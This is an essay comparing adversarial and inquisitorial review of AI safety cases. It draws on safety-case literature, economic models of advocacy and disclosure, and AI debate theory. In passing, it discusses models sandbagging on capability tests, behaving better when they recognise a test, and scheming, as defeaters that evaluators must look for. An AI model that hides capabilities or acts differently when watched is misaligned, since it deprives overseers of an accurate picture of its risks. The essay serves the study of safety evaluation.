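# Adversarial and inquisitorial scrutiny of AI developers' safety claims

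## Safety claims and two ways of testing them

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish arguments that those systems are safe enough to release. Each company writes the argument for its own system and has a financial and reputational interest in the conclusion, so someone else has to look for what the argument leaves out. Courts have long had two models for this kind of work. In adversarial procedure, two opposed parties each build a case and a judge chooses between them. In inquisitorial procedure, a neutral official leads the inquiry and collects the evidence on both sides. The practical question for AI is which model uncovers more flaws, and under what conditions.

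A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, or a way of using it, carries acceptably low risk. It can be a single sentence in a launch announcement or a full safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and that aviation, defence and other industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their company-wide risk management policies. Developers also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers their models pose and often serve the same purpose as a safety case.

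### A safety case and what can break it

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's sketch of a case for a chatbot, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

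A developer might want to show that a new model cannot break into a company's network. Testing it on a real network would be dangerous, so the developer uses what *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls an inability argument, which claims that the model could not carry out a serious intrusion even with every safeguard removed. The argument relies on an easier exercise. An intruder has to find weaknesses in a login system, so a model that cannot find them even when given the relevant information cannot manage the whole attack. The evidence is a test report showing that the model failed the exercise even after the developer gave it extra training on solutions written by human experts.

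A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, invalidates a step in the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, for example that a customer has already used an early copy of the model to break into a server. An undermining defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that the model may have recognised it was being tested and failed on purpose (sandbagging). An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the developer tested the bare model, but a real attacker would add scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps), and models often do much better with it. The claim then does not follow from the test results, even if they are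 all accurate.

How much damage the sandbagging doubt does depends on a comparison that is easy to skip. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend weighing a piece of evidence e by how much likelier it is if the claim c is true than if c is false. One measure they describe, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

which sits near zero for worthless evidence and below zero for evidence against the claim. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a harmless model fails the login exercise 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail it only 5% of the time, the measure comes to 0.90 and the test is worth a lot. If dangerous models sandbag and fail it 90% of the time, the measure drops to about 0.03 on exactly the same test result. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly want people to make this comparison informally, in words like "low" and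 "high". The gain is that somebody has to imagine the claim being false.

The top claim in a safety case usually depends on every step, so one broken step can defeat the whole case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates this effect for a seven-part fragment of a case about cyber misuse. Reaching 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in every part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. A defeater that lowers confidence in a single part to 80% would reduce confidence in the conclusion to about 77%. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and have no backup. A case with several separate lines of support for the same claim might hold up better.

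### Why authors miss their own gaps

These defeaters are easy to state once somebody has thought of them. A danger that the document never mentions is harder to spot. Clymer and colleagues, drawing on the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson's paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), write that safety arguments often leave out important considerations or ways that harm could occur, and that evaluators may not notice. An evaluator who reads the intrusion case above will check the test, the extra training and the inference, but may never wonder whether the model could help somebody persuade an employee to reveal a password.

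Leveson's explanation is confirmation bias, which can occur without dishonesty. In her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says that people interpret evidence in a way that confirms the goal they have set themselves. An author who sets out to prove a system safe will therefore find supporting evidence whether or not the system is safe. Defenders of safety cases largely accept this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection.

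Leveson's remedy for this bias is to refuse to certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety. In his *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas platforms in the 1990s, accepts her point about bias but replies that British and Australian offshore regulators insist on rigorous challenge to the safety case for this reason. He also finds no source for her statement that industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. However, the challenge works only if the regulator's staff find what the operator missed, and he gives no figures for how often they do.

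Challengers have a harder job when they arrive late. Bloomfield and Rushby think competent outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias, but observe that they usually come in periodically and mostly towards the end. By then, a flaw is expensive to fix and unwelcome to hear about. Barrett and colleagues write of developers' "inevitable blindspots" and want challengers both inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in its reasoning. They call the outsiders safety-case red-teamers, after the red team, a group told to make a system or an argument fail.

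### Contest and inquiry

A red-teamer is an opponent, while Wilkinson's regulator is closer to an investigator. Legal scholars have long argued about this difference. The encyclopedia article *Adversary System* contrasts the adversarial trial, a regulated contest between prosecution and defence, with the inquisitorial trial, an official inquiry. The two differ even before trial. In a contest, each side prepares its own case and chooses what to show the judge, whereas in an inquiry a nonpartisan agency compiles a single file. In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to harassment complaints on the chat platform Discord and describe it as a matter of whether the parties or the judge control the investigation.

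Lawyers who favour adversarial trials say that an official who runs an investigation cannot keep an open mind about it and has too little incentive to be thorough. Critics doubt that two zealous partisans are the best way to find the truth, and point out that the defendant's chances depend on being able to pay for good counsel. European theorists also worried that if criminal trials were left to the parties, a passive court might convict an insane defendant who, for strategic reasons, never raised the defence of insanity. A judge who only listens does not hear facts that neither side finds useful. Scrutiny of an AI developer could fail in the same way if the developer and its challenger both had reasons to avoid a subject.

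Wang and colleagues state that no legal system is purely adversarial or purely inquisitorial. French criminal procedure uses inquisitorial methods in its early stages and adversarial cross-examination later, according to Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025). In American federal courts, which are otherwise adversarial, an official gathers information for a report that the judge can read before sentencing. Scholars still disagree about how to define the two terms and whether to keep them, according to the abstract of *Toward an Account of the Nineteenth-Century Emergence of the Comparative Accusatorial/Inquisitorial Divide*.

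Experimenters avoided the dispute by simplifying the models. In the laboratory studies that *Adversary System* describes, the adversarial version has two partisan advocates who present proof and argument to a decision-maker, and the inquisitorial version has one official who inquires into everything. Applied to safety claims, adversarial scrutiny is review in which someone is assigned or rewarded to argue against the claim, and a separate judge decides whether it stands. Inquisitorial scrutiny is review in which a neutral investigator directs the search for evidence on both sides. The judge can be a court, a regulator, a company board, or a person or model in an experiment.

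### Role, appointment, access and decision

People who call for "independent adversarial review" of AI developers are usually asking for several things at once. Such a review involves four choices that can vary separately: whether the reviewer attacks the claim or weighs it, who appoints and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer may see, and who decides. The outside red-teamers that Barrett and colleagues recommend differ from a developer's ordinary safety staff in both their instructions and their employer. If they found more flaws, either difference could be the cause. The distinction matters because a company can immediately order its own staff to attack a safety case, while independent review costs more and is harder to arrange.

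The table gives the usual answers for five arrangements. Particular cases depart from them.

| Arrangement | Role | Who appoints and pays | What the reviewer may see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Opponent | The developer | Potentially everything, including unreleased models | The developer's management or board |
| Invited external reviewer | Investigator, opponent or both | The developer invites; the developer or an outside funder pays | What the developer agrees to share | The developer |
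| Uninvited outside critic | Usually an opponent | Nobody appoints; an employer, a donor or the critic pays | Published documents and products on sale | No formal judge; readers make up their own minds |
| Regulator's investigator | Neutral investigator | The state | What the law lets the regulator demand | The regulator, often with appeal to a court |
| Lawsuit | Opponent | The plaintiff | What the court orders the developer to hand over | A judge or jury |

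Reviewers who are more independent of the developer tend to have less access, with internal red teams at one extreme and outside critics at the other. A reviewer generally needs legal powers to have both independence and access, and the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some such powers. Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator sometimes acts as both reviewer and decision-maker. This raises the old complaint that investigating judges rule on cases they have already made up their minds about.

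Reviewers can act as both investigators and opponents within a single review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's case that its models cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals of their own. In the review process it sets out, team members first read the case separately to avoid groupthink. They act as investigators when they check the case against safety-case standards and read the literature it cites, and as opponents when they brainstorm other routes to harm and develop counter-cases. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has similarly reviewed developers' risk reports as an invited outsider.

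### Putting an AI system on trial

A counter-case is a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving it to a different team, whose viewpoint might reveal defeaters that the original authors did not expect. The new team can start from the developer's case, since every claim in it is a possible source of defeaters. Its task is also easier, because the developer must defend every step and the new team needs only one strong defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that a team working completely independently may structure its argument so differently that many of its objections miss the case they were meant to test.

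Clymer and colleagues turn this into a proposal for regulators. The regulator would read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case" from a competent group of third-party experts, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial.'" The two sides would ideally exchange arguments several times and meet in person. The evaluators would then decide on the basis of both cases. Clymer and colleagues model this process on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committee, where outside experts deliberate, members of the public can often take part, most of the discussion is on the record and the committee votes. Regulators could fund red-teaming organisations and create incentives for other outside experts to join in, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

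On the four questions, the proposal specifies an adversarial role, public funding and a separate judge. It does not spell out what the risk-case team may see, which could matter as much as the rest. In the intrusion example, someone with only the published report can guess that the test was too easy, but needs access to the model to show it. Equal effort is also a rough measure of fairness, because the opponent needs only one good defeater, while the developer starts with years of knowledge about its own system.

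Feakins and colleagues object on historical grounds. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the Nimrod Review into the loss of a British military aircraft, recalled its recommendation that "risk cases" replace safety cases. Authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because Clymer and colleagues want to use the two side by side, and the rejection of a replacement is little evidence against reading both documents together. It does mean that the long record of safety cases in other industries cannot be used to support the trial format.

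A paid opponent can also raise superficial objections that weaken the evaluation of a case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of these objections, which it calls "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A developer can look thorough by answering many of them. As a remedy, the paper proposes a written rationale for each defeater. This matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer can then check the reasoning.

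### Accidents and hostile actors

A deeper doubt concerns the safety case itself, which engineers developed for reactors, aircraft and oil platforms, where the main danger is accidents. By contrast, a criminal who wants to misuse a model will look for the weakest point in the safety argument, and a sufficiently capable model might do so on its own. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases developed as separate fields, and that efforts to combine them have met practical difficulties. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour assurance cases, report seeing them flounder when applied to machine learning and to security-focused applications.

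The weak point of the inability argument is its last step. In Clymer and colleagues' version, this step is that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the AI systems themselves at finding ways to cause harm. They concede that red teams will inevitably miss some of these ways. The developer therefore has to either show a margin of safety, for example by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task, or watch for new scaffolding and tricks after release.

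This doubt probably weakens a developer's unchallenged case more than it weakens adversarial review, since an opponent looking for one fatal gap is at least behaving like an attacker. But attackers keep working after the counter-case is finished. Clymer and colleagues therefore want auditors to monitor systems continuously and regulators to revoke approval when new evidence invalidates the original case.

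### What would count as better

One structure of scrutiny is better than another if, with the same resources and access, it finds more of the real flaws in safety claims and raises fewer false alarms. False alarms matter because a reviewer who objects to every line will catch every flaw but be useless. Resources must be equal because two rival teams may outperform one investigator merely by doing more work. Access must be equal because, if an investigator with a legal right to internal documents outperforms a critic who has only a published PDF, the difference may be due to the documents rather than the structure.

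Missed flaws and false alarms also need separate counts, because people do not value them equally. Anglo-American criminal courts set high barriers to conviction, which protect innocent defendants but let some guilty ones go. *Adversary System* notes that these barriers can lower the total number of correct verdicts, a tradeoff that defenders of the system knowingly accept. Safety cases start from the opposite presumption, that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A false alarm there causes delay and costs money, while a missed flaw could lead to deaths. Perceived fairness to the parties is a separate matter. Wang and colleagues cite work in which people often see adversarial procedure as fairer, while inquisitorial procedure aims more directly at the truth.

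To measure what share of the flaws a reviewer found, we need to know how many there were, and nobody knows that for a real safety case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. According to Wilkinson, this is partly because major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a document prevented one. Much of the usable evidence therefore comes from settings where the truth is known in advance, because a theorist assumed it or an experimenter built it in.

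## Economic models of advocates and neutral investigators

Since the 1980s, economists have compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures using small mathematical models of a trial. The economist specifies what is true, who knows what, and what each person wants, then works out what the judge will learn if everyone acts in their own interest. Most of these models concern courts, lobbying or company budgets. They apply to safety claims if the developer wants a claim accepted, the critic wants it rejected, and the judge wants to get it right. Their results conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about who holds the information.

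### Inference from silence

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a judge may be able to learn all the relevant facts without competition between interested parties, which is conventionally thought to bring them out. In their model, the parties' information is verifiable, so they can hide evidence but cannot forge it. A single party is then enough if the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows both what that party could prove and what it wants.

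To illustrate, suppose a developer knows how often its model fails a safety test and can either prove the failure rate or say nothing. The judge considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the judge assumed that a silent developer had the average rate, 50%, every developer with a lower rate would publish it. The judge would then infer that silent developers had rates above 50%, averaging 75%, so those between 50% and 75% would publish too. The same reasoning repeats, with no critic involved, until only a developer with a 100% failure rate has nothing to gain by publishing.

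A small cost of reporting stops this process early. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, Emons and Fluet (2016) studied parties who must spend time or money to present what they know, and found that they typically never reveal everything. Suppose that publishing hurts a developer as much as a failure rate ten points higher would. Developers with failure rates above 80% stay silent, and the judge assumes 90% for all of them. A developer at exactly 80% is equally badly off whether it publishes or stays silent. The judge cannot distinguish 81% from 100%, and that difference might matter a great deal.

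A judge who takes documents at face value learns only what somebody chooses to present. An opponent helps because it wants to show the facts that the other side wants to hide. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, as the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, all the information is revealed if, in every possible state of the world, some party wants that state known. Sharply opposed interests can therefore make up for a judge's lack of knowledge or sophistication. In other settings, the judge must be sceptical as well as hear from competing parties. Laboratory experiments can test whether real judges are sceptical enough.

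### Paying someone to search both sides

The parties in those models already have the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would gather them. In the version by Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, a decision-maker can move policy in direction A or B, or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for A and, independently, for B. Searching one side costs an agent K and produces evidence with probability x. The decision-maker changes policy if the search produces evidence for only one direction, and keeps the status quo if it produces evidence for both or neither.

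The important assumption concerns pay. Nobody can prove in a contract dispute how hard an agent searched or what the agent found, so pay can depend only on the decision. Consider a single investigator who has searched one side and found something. A discovery on the other side would return the decision to the status quo. If s is the investigator's pay under the status quo and w the pay after a change, continuing is worthwhile only if

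x(s − w) ≥ K.

If the first search found nothing, a discovery on the second side would cause a change, so continuing is worthwhile only if

x(w − s) ≥ K.

No pair of payments satisfies both conditions. If an investigator finds two conflicting pieces of evidence, the decision and the investigator's pay are the same as if nobody had looked.

The problem is milder if the investigator must commit to both searches before seeing any results, but paying for both is still expensive. Let x be 0.4 and K be 1. The second search raises the chance of a change only from 0.40 to 0.48, so the bonus for a change has to be 12.5 to make that search worth its cost. The decision-maker then pays 6 on average for two searches that cost 2 in total. Two advocates, each rewarded only when the decision goes their way, need a bonus of about 4.17 each, and the decision-maker pays them a total of 2 on average. If x is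 one half or more, no bonus is enough to make a single investigator search both sides.

This argument for advocates depends on the assumption about pay. A regulator who can inspect an investigator's working notes, or pay for each documented flaw, avoids the problem without hiring an opponent. The model also leaves out a drawback of partisanship, which is that partisans may conceal what they find. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models advisers who share the decision-maker's goals but start with different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to gather information but reveals less of it. The decision-maker should still choose an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat.

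If two advocates search at the same time and one finds evidence early, the other may have no reason to continue unless the decision-maker also pays for keeping the status quo. That payment can let both advocates collect money without working for it. Beniers and colleagues show that searching in turn reduces this waste, because the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found. A safety case followed by a counter-case follows this order. However, searching in turn either delays the decision or, if the deadline is fixed, reduces the amount of searching.

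### The burden of proof

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found the adversarial procedure strictly better than the inquisitorial one, even though he assumed a neutral arbitrator who is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from allocating the burden of proof, which lets the judge learn something when neither side presents conclusive evidence.

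In a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, a safety claim is true half the time. The developer has proof of whether it is true with probability 0.9 and the critic with probability 0.3, and each shows it only when it helps their own case. A neutral arbitrator who investigates alone finds proof with probability 0.6, the average of the two, and otherwise guesses, so the arbitrator is wrong 20% of the time.

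If the parties report instead of the neutral arbitrator, silence from both sides suggests that the claim is false, because the developer can prove a true claim nine times in ten. A judge who rejects every unproved claim errs only when the claim is true and the developer lacks proof, which happens 5% of the time. If the judge puts the burden on the critic and accepts every claim the critic fails to refute, the error rate rises to 35%, far higher than the neutral arbitrator's.

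In this example, the two procedures tie when both parties have the same chance of holding proof. The adversarial procedure does better when one party has a higher chance and the judge knows which one. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin (1996) attributes this result to increasing returns, meaning that improvements in an interested party's information become more valuable as that party learns more, while improvements in an arbitrator's information do not. In the example, improving the critic's information makes no difference until the critic is better informed than the developer.

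This supports the convention that a system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, since the developer is more likely to have the proof. It is weaker support for hiring critics. The judge in the example would do equally well without the critic, because the gain comes entirely from the rule about silence. A regulator who both investigates and rejects unproved claims would have both advantages, but Shin's comparison does not include one, since his arbitrator relies only on their own investigation.

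A judge can sometimes learn more by refusing to hear one side. In Emons and Fluet's model of reporting costs, two parties with equal costs both stay silent when the truth is near what the judge already expects. If the judge's expectations follow a bell curve, these are the most common cases. Barring one party forces the other to report or face an unfavourable decision, which moves the unreported cases to one end of the curve, where few cases lie. Emons and Fluet call this a crude form of commitment. It works because both parties know the same facts, so the judge loses no information by excluding one. If a critic had discovered something that the developer had missed, excluding the critic would keep it from the judge.

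### Best evidence against average evidence

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat a trial as a statistical problem. In the adversarial regime, the judge sees the most favourable item from each side and bases the estimate on the difference between them. In the inquisitorial regime, a neutral investigator reports the average of a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is unbiased. Neither regime is always better.

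Whether the investigator or the contest gives the better estimate depends on the evidence. In a simple example, there are ten pieces of evidence, each a number scattered around the true value. The investigator reports their mean. In the contest, one side presents the highest number, the other presents the lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint. Both methods are right on average, so the better one is whichever has the smaller variance, meaning that its estimates vary less from case to case.

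If the evidence is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the midpoint has a variance of 1/264 and the mean has a variance of 1/120. The contest is more precise in this case because the range has fixed limits and the two extremes nearly always lie close to them. If the evidence follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve), the mean has a variance of 0.10 and the midpoint about 0.19. Extreme values from a bell curve vary widely from sample to sample, and the judge in the contest ignores the eight items in between.

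The midpoint is a close simplification of Kobayashi and Froeb's estimator. If each side's best item is scored by how far it favours that side from a neutral point of zero, the difference between the two scores is twice the midpoint. Their model also includes the cost of producing evidence, which the illustration omits.

If only the developer can collect evidence, and it reports the best of ten uniformly distributed items, that item averages 0.91 when the true centre is 0.50. A judge who treats the item as typical overestimates the centre by 0.41, but can subtract this bias if they know the item was the best of ten. The corrected estimate has a variance of about 0.007, slightly lower than that of the neutral investigator's mean.

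When evidence follows a bell curve, not knowing the number of tests distorts the judge's estimate more. The best of ten results averages 1.54 standard deviations above the truth, and the best of a hundred averages 2.51. If the judge corrects for ten tests but the developer ran a hundred, the estimate is still about 0.97 standard deviations too high. If an honest developer ran only one test, the same correction makes the estimate 1.54 too low on average. The number of tests is private information, a decisive fact that only one party knows, and the developer's logs are the natural place to find it.

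An opponent fixes this only if it can afford to test as well. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) found that the adversarial procedure always has lower social costs for a given level of justice. But the parties' spending on investigation depends mainly on their individual wealth, so the procedure may deliver the wrong level of justice, at a higher social cost and with large inequalities. The inquisitorial procedure may be better overall because the state controls all the spending.

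The bell-curve example shows the same effect. If the developer runs a hundred tests and the critic runs ten separate ones, the midpoint between their best items is about 0.48 too favourable to the developer. Public funding for counter-cases, as Clymer and colleagues propose, would reduce this bias if it paid for a comparable amount of testing, but not if it paid only for writing.

### Exaggeration and rival interpretations

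*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) drops the assumption that nobody can falsify evidence. A plaintiff and a defendant both know the correct amount of damages, while the judge knows only the average for such cases. Testifying has a fixed cost, and distorting the truth adds a cost of κ times the square of the distortion, where κ measures how hard it is to lie convincingly. The added cost could be, for example, the higher fee an expert charges for a less honest report.

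When the parties decide for themselves whether to testify, at most one does. The plaintiff testifies if the true amount is well above the average, the defendant testifies if it is well below, and neither testifies if it is close to the average. Whoever testifies exaggerates, by up to 1/(2κ). The judge knows how much lying costs, so he can work out the exaggeration and recover the true amount. The money spent on falsification is therefore wasted, and the judge makes errors only when neither party testifies.

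In this model, "inquisitorial" means that the judge decides how many parties to hear. The model has no neutral search for evidence. A judge who orders both parties to testify gives each account half the weight, so each party gains less by exaggerating and exaggerates by only 1/(4κ). If κ is 0.5, a lone witness exaggerates by 1 and each of two opposed witnesses by 0.5. The two witnesses' distortions together cost half as much as the lone witness's, but the fixed cost of testifying doubles.

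Emons and Fluet find that the inquisitorial procedure does better when accuracy matters very little, because the judge can refuse all testimony, or very much, because the judge can order it in every case. Adversarial procedure does better in between, as long as the parties do not waste too much on falsification. When the fixed cost is low and falsification is cheap enough that parties do a lot of it, the inquisitorial procedure can be better however much accuracy matters. Accuracy presumably matters very much in safety decisions about severe harm, which favours a judge who can demand testimony.

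Two sides can also agree on every fact and dispute what the facts mean. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, model parties who offer competing explanations of the same evidence. The judge tries to choose the explanation that makes the evidence more likely. If L₁ and L₂ are those likelihoods, the first side wins with probability

L₁^λ / (L₁^λ + L₂^λ)

where λ measures the judge's skill. Suppose one explanation is three times as likely as the other. A judge with λ = 0 tosses a coin, a judge with λ = 1 chooses the better explanation 75% of the time, and a judge with λ = 2 does so 90% of the time.

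A perfect judge forces both sides to offer the most likely explanation, because any slanted account would lose to a more accurate one. With an imperfect judge, slanting is risky but can succeed. According to Froeb and colleagues, decisions then favour the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation, and this bias shrinks as the judge's skill or the amount of evidence grows. A developer and a critic could have this kind of dispute over whether a failed hacking exercise rules out a real attack, and a board without technical staff would be poorly equipped to judge it.

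### Questions and replies

Critics often have no evidence of their own and can only question the developer's. The legal equivalent is cross-examination. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model cross-examination in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* and find that it makes decisions worse unless the witness's own side can ask follow-up questions or the judge takes over the questioning.

Applied to a safety claim, the model places the burden of proof on the developer, and both sides spend money looking for evidence. Every case has one suggestive item of evidence, and some also have a conclusive one, but the judge does not know which cases have both. A developer who finds a favourable suggestive item and an unfavourable conclusive one will present the first and hide the second. The critic may also find the hidden item and produce it. Otherwise, the critic can only ask questions designed to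 show that the developer is hiding something.

Some honest developers fail those questions and some dishonest ones pass. A critic who wants to win picks the harshest line of questioning that the judge will still take seriously. If the developer fails, the judge is left exactly undecided about the claim and rejects it under the model's tie-breaking rule. That rejection is as likely to be wrong as right, so for given evidence, the questioning replaces some mistaken approvals with an equal number of mistaken rejections.

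Both sides then have less incentive to investigate. The developer is less likely to win with whatever it finds, and the critic can ask questions instead of looking for counter-evidence. Fluet and Lanzi give a numerical example in which the claim is true half the time, the suggestive item is right 70% of the time, and a conclusive item exists in half of cases.

| Procedure | Developer finds the evidence | Critic finds the evidence | Honest developers who fail questioning | Concealing developers who fail questioning | Correct decisions |
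|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Critic's questions only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Critic's questions, then follow-up by the developer's side | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

Follow-up questions restrain the critic, who has to choose a test that will hold up under them. The result is the same as if a neutral examiner had asked all the questions with the same tools. However, the improvement over no questioning is small and not guaranteed. In a second example, where the answers more often look like concealment whether or not there is any, the judge's accuracy is 71.7% with the critic's questions alone and 76.0% with follow-up, both below the 76.8% achieved with no questioning.

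Fluet and Lanzi's conclusions about questioning and follow-up do not depend on the critic being dishonest. In their main model, a critic who knows that the developer is hiding nothing still tries to suggest otherwise, but the conclusions did not change when they modeled a critic who refuses to mislead. The remedy is a right of reply or a neutral examiner. They mention a proposal for sexual assault hearings on American campuses in which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones.

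### When one party holds the model, the data and the logs

Competition brings out a fact if some party both knows it and wants it known. Suppose a developer's logs show that its model behaved better whenever it recognised a test. The developer would rather not publish this, and the critic who would publish it has never seen the logs. The models work best when the parties' information is correlated, meaning that their knowledge of the decisive facts overlaps and one can contradict the other. In Emons and Fluet's model, the two witnesses know the same facts, so the judge can weigh their exaggerations against each other. In the developer's case, the judge would hear an exaggeration from the developer and only a guess from the critic.

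A judge can draw an inference from a developer's silence without a critic, but only if the judge knows what the developer could have proved. If nobody outside the company knows whether it ran a particular test, its silence could mean that it hid the result or that it never ran the test. A duty to record every test and hand over the records would restore much of the inference. Fluet and Lanzi note the objection, from research on mandatory disclosure, that people who must reveal unwelcome findings have less reason to look for them. A disclosure rule for AI developers would probably also have to specify a minimum set of tests.

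Other dangers are unknown to everyone. If a model deliberately fails a capability test and the developer does not notice, no rule about silence will reveal it, so somebody has to search for it. In Beniers and colleagues' sequential version, the second advocate needs a reward of K/x, where K is the cost of a search and x is the chance that it succeeds. For illustration, a critic with a 40% chance of finding a flaw needs a reward of 2.5 times the cost. If lack of access to the model cuts that chance to 1%, the reward has to be 100 times the cost. A funder would do better to get the critic access to the model than to raise the reward.

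Fluet and Lanzi's formulas give a rough estimate of how much questioning affects accuracy. Without questioning, removing the critic's ability to find evidence in their first example lowers the share of correct decisions from 76.8% to 73.9%. If the critic can then question the developer but the developer's side cannot follow up, the share drops to 70.9%. With follow-up, or with a neutral examiner asking the questions, it rises to 76.3%, which almost makes up for the critic's lack of evidence. A judge who could see all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time.

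## Computational models of debate

A judge can have all the evidence and still lack the time or skill to work through it. Computer scientists study this limit by asking how hard a question a weak judge can settle with help from stronger parties that may be lying. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers the same question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The systems learn by playing against copies of themselves, so they are equally able. The paper proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard for people to grade, but the same mathematics describes a developer and a critic if its assumptions hold.

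### Narrowing a dispute to one step

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16. Bob knows there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make Alice divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she says four in 1–8 and three in 9–16. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice divides it into two in 9–12 and one in 13–16, and Bob disputes the figure for 9–12. She then claims one in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob disputes 9–10, and Alice has to name the prime. She says 9. The judge works out that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses.

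The judge checked a few additions and tested one number. If Alice's total is false, the sum she gives for at least one half must be false too, so Bob can always find a false claim to challenge. He can find none if she tells the truth. Each step halves the range, so a billion numbers would take only about 30 steps.

### What an ideal debate can settle

To measure how far this goes, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one system offers an answer, such a judge can settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. An opponent with one reply extends the range. Alice now wins if she can make a statement x that survives every possible reply y:

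∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Working this out directly would mean examining an astronomical number of games, but a novice could watch two perfect players and count the score.

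The theorem assumes perfect play. For real systems, the success of debate depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder, and they treat this as an empirical question in each setting.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one that does not follow from its inputs. With s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to find that step and check it, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The paper's headline figure, about 20 queries for a million-bit input however complex the problem, is optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum and the formula allows up to 43 for a trillion steps. The judge still reads very little, but Alice has to write out all trillion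 steps, and the result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Questioning a single system

Interactive proofs model an inquisitorial judge, who questions one system that may be lying and has no opposing debater to rely on. The judge picks some questions at random so that the system cannot prepare for them. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that this procedure also settles every problem in PSPACE. The proof turns the claim into a statement about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree ten agree at most at ten points, so checking one point chosen at random from a million exposes a false polynomial at least 99.999% of the time.

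In theory, then, the opponent adds nothing, but the two procedures demand different things of the judge. A debate judge has to check only one step but relies on one of the debaters being truthful. The judge in an interactive proof trusts nobody but has to do the algebra, which requires someone to write the whole question as an explicit computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that interactive proofs break down if some steps are human judgements or web searches, which have no formula. The debate theorem still holds in that case.

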